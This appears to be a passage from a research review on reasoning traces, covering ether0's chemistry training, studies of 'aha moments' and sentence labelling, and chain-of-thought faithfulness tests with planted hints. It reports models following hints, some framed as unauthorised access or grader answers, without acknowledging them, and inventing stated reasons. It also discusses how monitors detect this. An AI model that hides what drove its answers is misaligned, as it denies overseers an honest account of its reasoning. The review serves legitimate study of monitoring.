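If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage $A_i$ is about 1.7 and that of each failure is about −0.6. Training makes every token in the successful response more likely, including any false statements and pointless detours. The reward was all-or-nothing except for partial credit for a correct formula and a late bonus for avoiding undesirable chemical groups, and both of these depended only on the answer. A small penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model applied to the reasoning text too, but it didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

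In the announcement, also called *ether0*, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) write that the reasoning tokens emerge "based only on the correctness of the final answer". This describes the reinforcement learning but not the two imitation stages, in which the researchers selected and edited the text. Before the first imitation stage, a language model shortened the DeepSeek traces and was instructed to keep any verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. The researchers later counted these four moves, so any rise in the counts started from a level they had helped to set.

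Before the second imitation stage, GPT-4.1 rated the specialists' reasoning, and the researchers removed traces with typos, nonsense formatting, non-English characters or irrelevant content. After this filter removed Arabic characters, the model began using Cyrillic ones in the next round of reinforcement learning. The researchers then added a software filter for other scripts.

### How the counts changed

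A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, read ether0's responses to test questions throughout training. It had a separate prompt for each move, with examples, and returned the number of times the move occurred. Narayanan and colleagues found that the tasks fell loosely into three patterns:

| Tasks | Counted moves | Length of text | Benefit from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula, or with a given formula and functional groups | Increased | Increased | Marked |
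| Turn a systematic name into a structure; predict a reaction's product | Changed little | Increased | Modest |
| Change a molecule's solubility; complete a partial molecule | Changed little | Changed little | None clear |

They infer that training selectively amplifies the moves in tasks where structured reasoning is an advantage. Both the text and the counts grew in the formula tasks, but in the name and reaction tasks the text grew and the counts hardly changed, so longer text doesn't necessarily contain more of the moves. A rate per thousand words would be more informative than a count per response, because a trace that doubles in length and goes from two checks to four still has the same number of checks per page.

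The text may also have grown for reasons unrelated to chemistry. The training objective averages over the tokens in each response, so a wrong answer with 1,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer with 500. When most attempts fail, this can favour longer text that doesn't improve the answers.

The same specialist learned both formula tasks, so they don't provide independent evidence. That specialist was also the only one to receive partial credit. The solubility specialist trained for only 167 steps, compared with 918 for the formula specialist, so it had less opportunity to develop new habits. These differences could explain part of the contrast between tasks.

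Accuracy rose in every task during specialist training, including the two in which the counts and the length barely changed, so a model can evidently improve without using these moves more often. For solubility, it might just learn which chemical group to attach. Under looser checks on whether a molecule was plausible, models inserted hydrazines to raise solubility and peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms. These are also strategies, but they are visible in the answers, and none of the four counts would include them.

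### A search for a plant pigment

Narayanan and colleagues annotate in detail one trace in which the model must propose a likely structure for a compound with the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₇, found in plants of the genus Plumbago. The expected answer is azaleatin, a yellow pigment.

The trace starts with flavonoids, a large family of plant compounds, and compares known ones with the formula. Apigenin with an extra carbon is two oxygens short, and luteolin with a methyl group is one short. Quercetin is C₁₅H₁₀O₇, so replacing one of its hydrogens with a methyl group gives the right formula. The trace returns to other flavonoids before settling on quercetin. A chemist could follow this search and check the arithmetic. Other passages are wrong or unintelligible. The trace gives quercetin's mass as 338 when it is about 302, and a late sentence refers to a "DMSO query", although that solvent has no obvious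 role here.

Near its end, the trace includes a proposal to "verify Quercetin-C", which isn't a standard chemical name. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the model didn't know the name azaleatin and used Quercetin-C to mean quercetin with an extra methyl group. This is plausible because the surrounding lines discuss adding a methyl group to quercetin. But a chemist might also read the C as the label of a third candidate, or as a sign that the methyl group is attached to a carbon atom. The trace ends with a structure that has the methyl on the oxygen at position 3, but azaleatin has it on the oxygen at position 5, according to ChEBI, a database of biologically relevant chemicals. If Quercetin-C referred to that final structure, it wasn't azaleatin. The task accepted any molecule with a similarity score of at least 0.7 to the true one, so an answer could count as correct without being exact.

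This passage also shows how much a count depends on its rules. The lines after "let's verify" only repeat that methylated quercetin fits the formula, although the phrase itself looks like a clear case of verification. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which labels similar moves in another model's reasoning, instructs its judge to classify a step as "other" if its conclusion has already appeared, even when the step looks like a check, so this one wouldn't count as verification under that rule.

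### When readers supply the meaning

In another run, the word "reductamol" appeared around step 50 and remained common for the rest of training. The announcement doesn't explain what it means. A chemist might take it as a plan to make an alcohol by reduction, since it resembles "reduction" and has the "-ol" ending of an alcohol. Training also strengthens every token in a successful response, so the word could have spread just because it appeared in some early successes.

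To find out, a researcher could collect the traces that contain "reductamol" and check whether the answers share a chemical feature. The researcher could then replace the word with a neutral one partway through a trace to test whether the answer depends on it. A single use, like the one printed example of "Quercetin-C", is much harder to interpret because there are no other uses to check a guess against.

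Common names in a trace can also mislead readers. According to its model card, ether0 often confuses lysine with glutamic acid when a question uses their common names, so a reader who sees "lysine" in such a trace may picture a different molecule from the one the model is working with.

Five experts in chemistry or chemical engineering each rated 15 traces on a five-point scale. They judged whether the reasoning was free of contrived or performative passages, whether the answer followed from the trace without sudden leaps, and whether the trace explored or backtracked. Narayanan and colleagues report that the experts found the reasoning generally coherent and the path from question to answer logical. In the rubric, "faithful" means free of sudden leaps, although the experts could examine only the text.

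According to the announcement, some chemists found the reasoning helpful or interesting, while others found it too alien to be useful, and it became more alien as training continued. The quality ratings GPT-4.1 gave the reasoning also fell during specialist training, most of all for chemical names, solubility and planning syntheses, even though the specialist models' answers improved.

### Three conclusions with different support

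The best-supported conclusion is that training with reasoning text improves performance. The researchers trained one model on the specialists' full responses and another on the same responses with the reasoning removed, keeping all other settings identical. The model trained with reasoning did better on most tasks. Because the comparison removes the whole reasoning text, the benefit could come from its content or from the extra computation that a longer response allows.

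A comparison of two training runs comes closer to testing the effect of the traces' content. In one run the model imitated only traces that had passed the GPT-4.1 quality filter, and in the other it imitated unfiltered ones. The model trained on filtered traces scored a few percentage points higher. The two datasets were nearly the same size, so the quality of the imitated text seems to matter somewhat. But the filter checked for typos and irrelevant passages, not for the four moves, and the traces it kept may also have contained different answers.

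There is reasonable evidence that the reasoning moves became more frequent in the formula tasks, if Llama's counts are accurate. Narayanan and colleagues do not report comparing those counts with labels from human readers.

Their design can't show that the moves caused the gain. Formula tasks are unusually easy to work through in writing, since a model can list the atoms, find a missing carbon and add it. The benefit might come mainly from writing out the list, with the phrases that a judge counts as checks adding little. Predicting a reaction's product has no check this simple, which could explain why that task had fewer new moves and a smaller benefit.

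*Critique-GRPO* (2025) prompts a judge to assess whether each kind of move contributed to a correct answer, but the reply is only the judge's reading of the text, so it doesn't show whether the move helped. A better test would repeat ether0's training with one instruction reversed, so that the summariser deletes the four moves from the DeepSeek traces without changing the traces' length. If accuracy on the formula tasks fell and stayed lower, the moves would probably matter for learning. The test still wouldn't show whether a particular change of approach improves a particular answer.

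*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives a general reason for caution in its title. The researchers train models both to reason and to answer directly. They also test whether a second model can predict the answer from only the question and the written reasoning. This is a more systematic way to look for the leaps that ether0's experts judged by eye, but reasoning can pass the test even if the first model didn't depend on it to reach its answer.

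### Later models in chemistry

Some chemistry models from 2026 are rewarded for different things than ether0 was. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts the intermediate stages of a reaction and receives a reward at each step. Rewarding each step can avoid reinforcing a false intermediate just because the final product is correct, which could happen in ether0.

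The same project shows that a model can pick up long reasoning by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from 3,650 examples with reasoning written by Gemini. Its accuracy at individual checkpoints was 59%, but it added too many intermediate steps and matched fewer complete pathways than the base model. The researchers attribute the extra steps to Gemini's detailed annotations. A reader who compared the model only before and after this stage might mistake the extra steps for more careful reasoning.

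*Logos* (2026) is closer to ether0's approach. A small model is first trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, then rewarded for producing chemically valid structures and for matching the known answers.

The word "exploration" is problematic here, as it was in reaction optimisation. A reviewer on the preprint review site PREreview objects to a molecular design study describing its model as exploring when it passes through worse intermediate molecules. The reviewer points out that a noisy search would do the same, and that the study trained each version of its model only once.

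*LatentChem* (2026) moves chemical reasoning out of written text and into the network's internal computation. Training rewards the model for giving an answer, for giving the right type of answer and for giving a correct one, so nothing in the reward requires readable reasoning. As such a model does more of its reasoning internally, a judge has fewer written reasoning moves to count.

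## Changes of approach in the middle of a trace

Backtracking is one of the moves that Narayanan and colleagues counted in ether0's traces. It often comes with a phrase such as "wait, let's try another way". DeepSeek's researchers highlighted a passage like this in 2025, and such passages are now widely called "aha moments". If the phrase marks a real change of strategy, a reader could find these changes in a long trace by searching for it.

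Most of the evidence on changes of approach comes from mathematics, puzzles and examination questions rather than experimental work. Software can check the answers to these problems, but the model receives no new data while it works on them. It has only its own reasoning to go on, whereas a chemist usually changes her approach because of an experimental result.

### What counts as a shift

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, the largest of these studies. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning and tested copies saved every 50 training steps. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car.

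To count as containing a shift, a trace must include a cue such as "wait", "scratch that" or "this fails because". It must also materially revise its earlier plan by rejecting a hypothesis, switching to another method or candidate answer, or resolving a contradiction. Software searched for the cues and labelled any trace without one as having no shift. GPT-4o classified the rest, and uncertain cases also counted as no shift.

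The instructions for human annotators include worked examples. In one, which counts as a shift, a trace starts to solve $x^2 - 5x - 14 = 0$ by completing the square, which proves awkward, and then factors the expression into $(x-7)(x+2)$ instead. Another trace uses the quotient rule throughout to differentiate $(x^2+3x+2)/(x+1)$. This doesn't count as a shift, and adding "wait" before a small correction wouldn't change that. Simplifying the fraction to $x+2$ first would have saved most of the work, but the label records only whether the approach changed.

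Real traces are harder to classify. One survey item involves two numbers with a greatest common divisor of 210. The trace gives 210 for both numbers, states that the question requires them to differ, and then considers "all combinations" without any clear new method. GPT-4o labeled this a shift, but it could be a single confused attempt. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority human label on 18 of 20 traces, a very small sample. Pairs of human annotators agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa averaged 0.42).

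### Fewer correct answers after a shift

Overall, 6.3% of traces contained a shift. Here are the results by task:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
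| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also pool the three tasks for the smallest model, which was correct in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of those without. This comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. If shifts had made no difference within any task, the pooled accuracy with a shift would still have been only about 5%.

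Much of the gap in mathematics, though not all, comes from the difficulty of the problems. Comparing attempts at the same problem shrinks the gap from 38 percentage points to about 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to about 5 for Llama. The models therefore tend to change approach on problems they would often fail anyway.

Even the remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach is harmful. A model may write "wait" because the attempt has already gone wrong, and without the change it might have been even less likely to succeed.

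The researchers also looked for "aha moments", which they defined more strictly than shifts. Earlier copies of the model had to fail a problem almost every time and rarely shift on it, and the current copy had to do better in traces with a shift than in its traces overall. Such cases were very rare. But training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, so few problems can have gone from unsolved to solved, which left few opportunities for an aha moment.

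It is also uncertain how far the results apply to capable reasoning models. The judge read at most the first 4,096 characters of a trace, roughly a thousand tokens, and the mathematics prompt capped the whole response at 750 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes far more. The setup probably restricted it, since it got only about half of the mathematics problems right, while DeepSeek reported 97.3% on the same benchmark. The paper also gives conflicting rates of shifts for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the tables.

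Not all of the shifts were spontaneous, since the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. Crosswords were the only task in which answers with a shift were correct more often than answers without one, and this difference was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

### Inducing a change of approach

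To test the effect of a shift, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted one by running each problem a second time with the same settings and an added instruction to reconsider and think step by step. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as about 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by less than half a percentage point, and accuracy on Rush Hour hardly changed.

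They conclude that triggering reconsideration reliably helps, especially when the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For the smallest model, higher entropy in the first attempt was associated with better results after the instruction. The results for the larger models support the conclusion less. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 points on a subset of the problems, but Llama lost 4, and neither benefited more from the instruction when it was uncertain.

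The gain also doesn't have to come from a new strategy, because a model could follow the added instruction to work carefully, step by step, by repeating the same method with fewer mistakes. To separate these effects, a researcher could add an instruction to work carefully but not to reconsider, and count how many of the corrected answers used a different method.

### Labelling every sentence

Looking only for changes of approach leaves out most of a trace. Schoenfeld's episode theory, based on 1980s recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on mathematics problems, describes the whole solution as a sequence of activities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first applied it to a reasoning model in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, labelling 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's answers to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test.

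Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, extended the scheme to 15 models and 100 harder problems. Each sentence receives one of eight labels. The rules below are theirs, with examples adapted to the chemist choosing a ligand:

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates the problem without inference | "We need the highest yield from three ligands." |
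| Analyse | Explains or deduces something with confidence, without calculating | "Heat speeds up the side reaction too, so hotter isn't always better." |
| Plan | Commits to a next step | "Next, compare A and C at 90 °C." |
| Implement | Carries out a step, such as a calculation | "60 − 40 = 20, so the yield rose by 20 points." |
| Explore | Suggests an idea without committing to it | "Maybe a bulkier ligand would help." |
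| Verify | Judges a result or method | "Let me double-check that 60%." |
| Monitor | Pauses or comments, without content about the problem | "Hmm, wait." |
| Answer | States an answer to the problem | "The best next run is C at 90 °C." |

In doubtful cases, the label depends on the rest of the sentence and the context. "Wait" by itself is Monitor, but "Wait, the problem says..." is Read. "Maybe we can try..." is Explore, but a calculation that follows it is Implement. A change of approach therefore has no label of its own and appears as a sequence of labels, such as Implement, Monitor, Explore, Plan.

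GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences. On 7,067 sentences that humans had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time. To find out which sequences of labels go with correct answers, Li, Fan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 500 traces from five open-weight reasoning models. It predicts correctness from the length of the response, the share of text under each label, and the number of times one label follows another.

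Correct answers were associated with moves from Explore to Monitor, from Explore to Analyse and from Monitor to Analyse. Incorrect answers were associated with a large share of Explore and with moves from Explore straight to Verify or Answer. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for each one-standard-deviation increase in Explore-to-Monitor moves, and about 40% lower for the same increase in the share of Explore. The researchers infer that models respond to uncertainty with further analysis in successful traces, but check or answer too soon in failed ones.

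Like the raw accuracy gap for shifts, the statistical model behind these associations does not account for which problem a trace is answering, and hard problems probably lead to both more exploration and more errors. Two of the three strongest signs of success also depend on the Monitor label, which GPT-5 recognised least well. GPT-5 missed 28% of the sentences that humans had labelled Monitor.

### A wider set of reasoning elements

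Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, take 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and sort them into four groups. An annotator asks a different question for each group:

- **Reasoning invariants:** Does the reasoning keep the properties that valid reasoning needs? One element is logical coherence, which a trace violates if it treats ligand C as both untested and known to fail.
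- **Meta-cognitive controls:** Does the reasoner select and monitor its own methods? Examples are assessing what it knows (self-awareness) and choosing between changing one variable at a time and changing several (strategy selection).
- **Representations:** How does the reasoner organise what it knows? It might arrange the facts by cause and effect, in a hierarchy, or simply in sequence.
- **Operations:** What does it do with that knowledge? It might verify a result, backtrack after a failure, or abstract a general rule from several cases.

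The sentence "Ligand C failed because it decomposed, so go back to A" involves backtracking, causal organisation and a choice of strategy, but Schoenfeld's scheme would give it a single label. The broader framework therefore captures more of what a sentence does, though judging logical coherence requires looking at more than one sentence.

The researchers applied the framework to 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. When people reached a wrong answer, their reasoning became less coherent and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. Incorrect model traces remained highly coherent. A reader who spots a colleague's mistakes by noticing confusion in the explanation would therefore miss many of a model's failures.

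When people or models reasoned successfully, they first identified the relevant features and constraints of the problem. Most often, though, models started to construct a solution before doing so.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues then turned the patterns in successful traces into instructions. For a dilemma, the model had to isolate the competing positions, propose several resolutions and trace the consequences of each. The strongest models gained 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 on ill-structured problems overall, but weaker models lost accuracy. For strong models at least, this is better evidence that the order of the steps matters than a correlation would be. But the instructions also contain advice on how to tackle the problem, which may account for part of the gain.

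### Checking intermediate solutions with a simulator

Both schemes label what a sentence appears to do but don't test whether the idea in it is any good. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used four puzzles whose solutions can be checked for correctness. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers extracted the candidate solutions from the thinking text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, recorded where each appeared in the trace, and used a simulator to check it move by move.

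In easy puzzles, the model often found the correct solution early and then considered wrong ones. In puzzles of medium difficulty, it considered wrong solutions first and found correct ones later. Above a certain difficulty, the traces contained no correct solution.

A change of approach may therefore lead away from a correct solution in an easy puzzle but towards one in a harder puzzle. A study that gives both kinds of change the same label and averages over them could find little effect even if the changes mattered a great deal.

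The best-known criticism of the Apple study concerns its claim that accuracy collapses on hard puzzles. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argued that some Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models' output limits, since a tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 moves. He also noted that River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people under certain restrictions, is impossible with six or more pairs and the boat size the study used. In his preliminary tests, models did well on 15 disks when they could write a program instead of listing every move.

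These objections are strong for the largest puzzles, but they don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The objections also have little bearing on the pattern in easy and medium puzzles, where the traces contain correct solutions.

Lawsen's program test reveals a limit of the simulator. A model may follow the right method but make a mistake on the hundredth move, and the simulator will reject that solution just as it rejects one based on a wrong method. The simulator checks only the solution, so a researcher still has to infer the strategy.

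### What labels measure and assume

Label counts can describe how models' writing differs. For instance, Li, Fan and colleagues found that exploration made up 9 to 14% of reasoning models' text, but less than 3% of ordinary models' text.

A researcher who treats a labelled shift as a change of strategy assumes that the text and the underlying decision change together. That assumption can fail. In the Corral study, GPT-4o corrected its file mistake, but its text didn't mention the correction. In the belief-action study, the agent usually settled on a move well before the move appeared in its text, so a "wait" might also appear after the change it seems to introduce.

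d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their method misses changes that the model doesn't put into words. As a check, human annotators read 100 mathematics responses without cue words and found no shifts in them. This supports using cue words to find written shifts, but the annotators could see only the text, so they couldn't have detected a change that left no mark on it.

Using these labels also assumes that a phrase means the same thing in a model's trace as in a student's speech. A student who says "hmm, wait" is probably monitoring her own progress, but a model may have learned the phrase by imitation. One small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output produced text with much the same mix of the eight labels as R1's, despite being a tiny fraction of R1's size. This shows that imitation can transfer the form of the reasoning, but it does not show that the small model's checks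 catch as many errors as R1's.

Researchers could test these assumptions with the reaction datasets that Akke and colleagues used, in which almost every combination a model considers has a known yield. They could extract the combinations from a raw trace in order, look up each yield, and see whether the candidates improve after a "wait". If the model still proposes the batch it was heading towards before the "wait", the change of approach was only in the text.

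## Planted hints and what traces leave out

A reader who labels the sentences in a trace can find a change of approach only if the model wrote it down. To measure how often traces leave out something that affected the answer, researchers have to know at least one cause of the answer beforehand. They usually plant one by adding a hint to the prompt, then check whether the answer changes to match it and look for the hint in the trace.

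### How a hint experiment works

This example of the procedure uses invented numbers. A researcher asks a reasoning model 1,000 chemistry questions with four options each and records the answers. For each question, she picks an option the model didn't choose and asks again, adding a sentence such as "a professor believes the answer is B". She keeps only the 200 questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, because nothing indicates that the hint affected the others. If 90 of the 200 traces mention the professor, the mention rate is 45%.

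Some of the 200 answers would have changed even without the hint, because a model doesn't always answer the same way twice. Suppose the model also switched to one of the two remaining options on 40 questions. If chance switches are equally likely to land on any option, about 20 of the 200 landed on the hinted one by chance. The hint didn't influence those 20 answers, so there was no influence for their traces to report. Without them, the rate is 90 out of 180, or 50%.

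This correction fails when the hint points to the right answer, because stray switches then aren't spread evenly. METR, which evaluates AI models, showed this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, without hints, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. In a hint experiment, those 16 would have looked like hidden uses of the hint.

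### Mention rates in 2025 and 2026

The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues. It used six kinds of hint on GPQA and on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned this in their traces in less than 2% of cases.

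Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models from nine model families, using the 198 GPQA science questions and 300 questions from MMLU. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, which largely avoids the problem METR found. Young detected mentions of the hint in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. Separately, software searched for set phrases and passed any trace without a match to three other judge models.

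| What the prompt added | Answers that switched | Credited by Sonnet 4 | Credited by phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that the model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
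| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The rate over all these cases was 69.7% by Sonnet 4's count. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation. A model's average also doesn't predict how it will treat a particular hint. GPT-OSS-120B, the open-weight model from the Corral study, credited hints 84.9% of the time overall but only 16.7% of the time when the hint was presented as the model's own earlier answer.

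Young didn't correct for answers that switched to the target option by chance. The sixth kind of hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With that hint, 186 of 5,976 answers switched to the target option. If about as many switched by chance in the first row of the table, and none of those traces credited the hint, the true rate of crediting the hint in that row would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The other rows would change less because they contain many more cases.

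DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the version of R1 may have been different. The judge may also have contributed to the gap.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares detectors on the same 10,276 traces. The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the phrase search alone, 82.6% with the phrase search and three judges, and 69.7% with Sonnet 4. The largest disagreement was over the hint that gave a professor's opinion, where the phrase search and its judges classified 883 traces as faithful that Sonnet 4 did not, and Sonnet 4 classified only two as faithful that they did not.

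Most of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "faithful". Young gives the example of a trace that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, then works through the chemistry and concludes that it also leads to B. A phrase search classifies the trace as faithful because it names the professor, while Sonnet 4 classifies it as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer.

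Young regards both readings as defensible. The stricter one is more useful for studying strategy. The trace is in the sample only because the model gave a different answer without the professor's suggestion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. A reader who wants to know why the model chose B would learn that the professor was in the prompt but would get the wrong reason for the choice. The looser reading suits monitoring that only has to detect the presence of an outside suggestion.

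The detector also affects which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the phrase search and its judges but seventh with Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which these figures contradict. No human labelled a sample of the traces, so the data don't show which detector is more accurate.

The AI safety group Redwood Research found a similar effect when it repeated Anthropic's experiment on thirty models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that Claude 3 Opus counted far fewer mentions of the hint than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. The rate from Claude 3 Opus was close to the 39% in Anthropic's paper, so the choice of judge may explain much of the difference between the published rates for R1. Redwood also found that R1 followed wrong hints much less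 often than Anthropic had reported, and couldn't explain why. An automated research system ran Redwood's experiments, and the human author estimates the chance that all the basic conclusions are accurate at about 85%.

### What the final answer omits

A model's thinking text and its final answer can differ in what they mention. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for keywords connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the 12 models had followed it:

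| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share with keywords only in the thinking text varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers contained no keywords in any of 819 cases.

Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. The prompt told the models to select one option, and in most of the extreme cases the answer was a single letter, which left no room to acknowledge a hint. The keyword lists also overstate how often the thinking text acknowledges hints. They include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", so a remark that a structure is consistent with its spectrum would count as acknowledging the hint about an earlier answer. Such accidental matches are more likely in long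 thinking texts. For that hint, keywords appeared somewhere in roughly 83% of cases, while Sonnet 4 classified 35.5% as acknowledging it.

In one of the more worrying cases, on a question about catheters in diabetic patients, DeepSeek-R1's thinking text contained medical reasons for option B, but the model followed the hint and chose D. Its answer explained D by a mechanism involving diluted urine that appears nowhere in the thinking text. A reader who saw only the answer would assume that this reasoning led to the choice.

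Text that a model writes after its thinking phase could leave out a consideration that appears in the thinking text, or include a reason that the model added afterwards. This matters for the beliefs that Akke and colleagues' judge read partly from visible answers, and for the Corral graphs of GPT-OSS-120B's ReAct thoughts. Young's 55.4% isn't an estimate of how often such omissions occur in those two cases, because a request for an explanation should at least prevent single-letter answers.

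### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might leave out a stray remark about a professor but report ordinary influences accurately. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions and their reversed versions without any hints, and some models still gave incompatible reasons for the same answer. Often the facts they cited changed. For example, the trace might include one release date for a film when the question asked whether it came out later than another film, and a different date when the question was reversed.

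When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the rate of contradictions rose slightly. With the larger budget, the model made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information. On hard mathematics problems, they also found traces that used a plainly illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented the result as proven. In a separate run, the same model classified the step as illogical.

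The highest contradiction rate, about 13%, isn't comparable to the much larger share of hints that traces omit. Hint studies count only cases in which a known cause changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues calculate their rate over all pairs of questions, including those where no bias affected the answers.

### Easy and hard hints

In its reply to the hint studies, METR argues that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything about it, because the network does a fixed amount of computation for each token and using the hint takes almost none of it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes the similar point that training for accuracy probably teaches a model to write down intermediate results it can't produce in a single step, but does little to encourage it to write anything else.

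If this is right, traces should be more complete when a hint takes work to use. METR tested this with 131 clues on mathematics problems that the models couldn't otherwise solve. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. An easy clue contained the number itself. A hard one might give it as the number of letters and spaces in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To measure difficulty, METR asked each model to solve the clue without reasoning first. It classed a clue as trivial if the model gave the right number at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a written trace if the model did so at most 1% of the time. The three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

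METR then examined 21,272 traces in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3-235B had used a clue that required written reasoning. It found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor acknowledged the clue, and it isn't certain about those.

This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the trace describes a dream in which the model had to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and gives 23 as the answer. METR counts this trace as faithful under the relaxed definition because it includes the calculation, even though it misstates where the calculation came from. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

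Monitoring for complicated misbehaviour may require only the model's calculation, but studying strategy also requires the reason for it, and the relaxed definition allows the stated reason to be wrong. METR's result therefore supports trusting a trace's account of what the model worked out, but gives much less support for trusting its account of why.

METR also built a detector, a second model that read the problem, the trace and the output and judged whether the solver had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clues were trivial, so a trace can reveal an influence without containing any acknowledgment of it. This accuracy may not carry over to other settings, because the two groups of traces came from different prompts and from problems of different difficulty, and the special prompts left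 odd phrases in the text. If only one trace in a hundred used a clue, about four in five of the traces the detector flagged would be false positives.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test for another reason. A hint towards ligand A might lead a model to write about A's strengths, and those sentences might then lead it to choose A. The trace would contain the steps through which the hint worked, even though it never mentioned the hint. Using a statistical method that separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text from the rest, they found that unmentioned hints can work this way. They claim only that leaving out the hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful. For the chemist, such a trace would still be incomplete, because it would give the argument for A but not the reason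 the model started with A.

### Newer models

Some evidence suggests that newer models mention hints more. In *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9% against 74.8% for the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B.

Redwood found the reverse for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 fairly often mentioned the hints it followed, while the GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most other models and rarely mentioned them. But Redwood could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the decline could come from a change in how OpenAI summarises traces rather than in the traces themselves.

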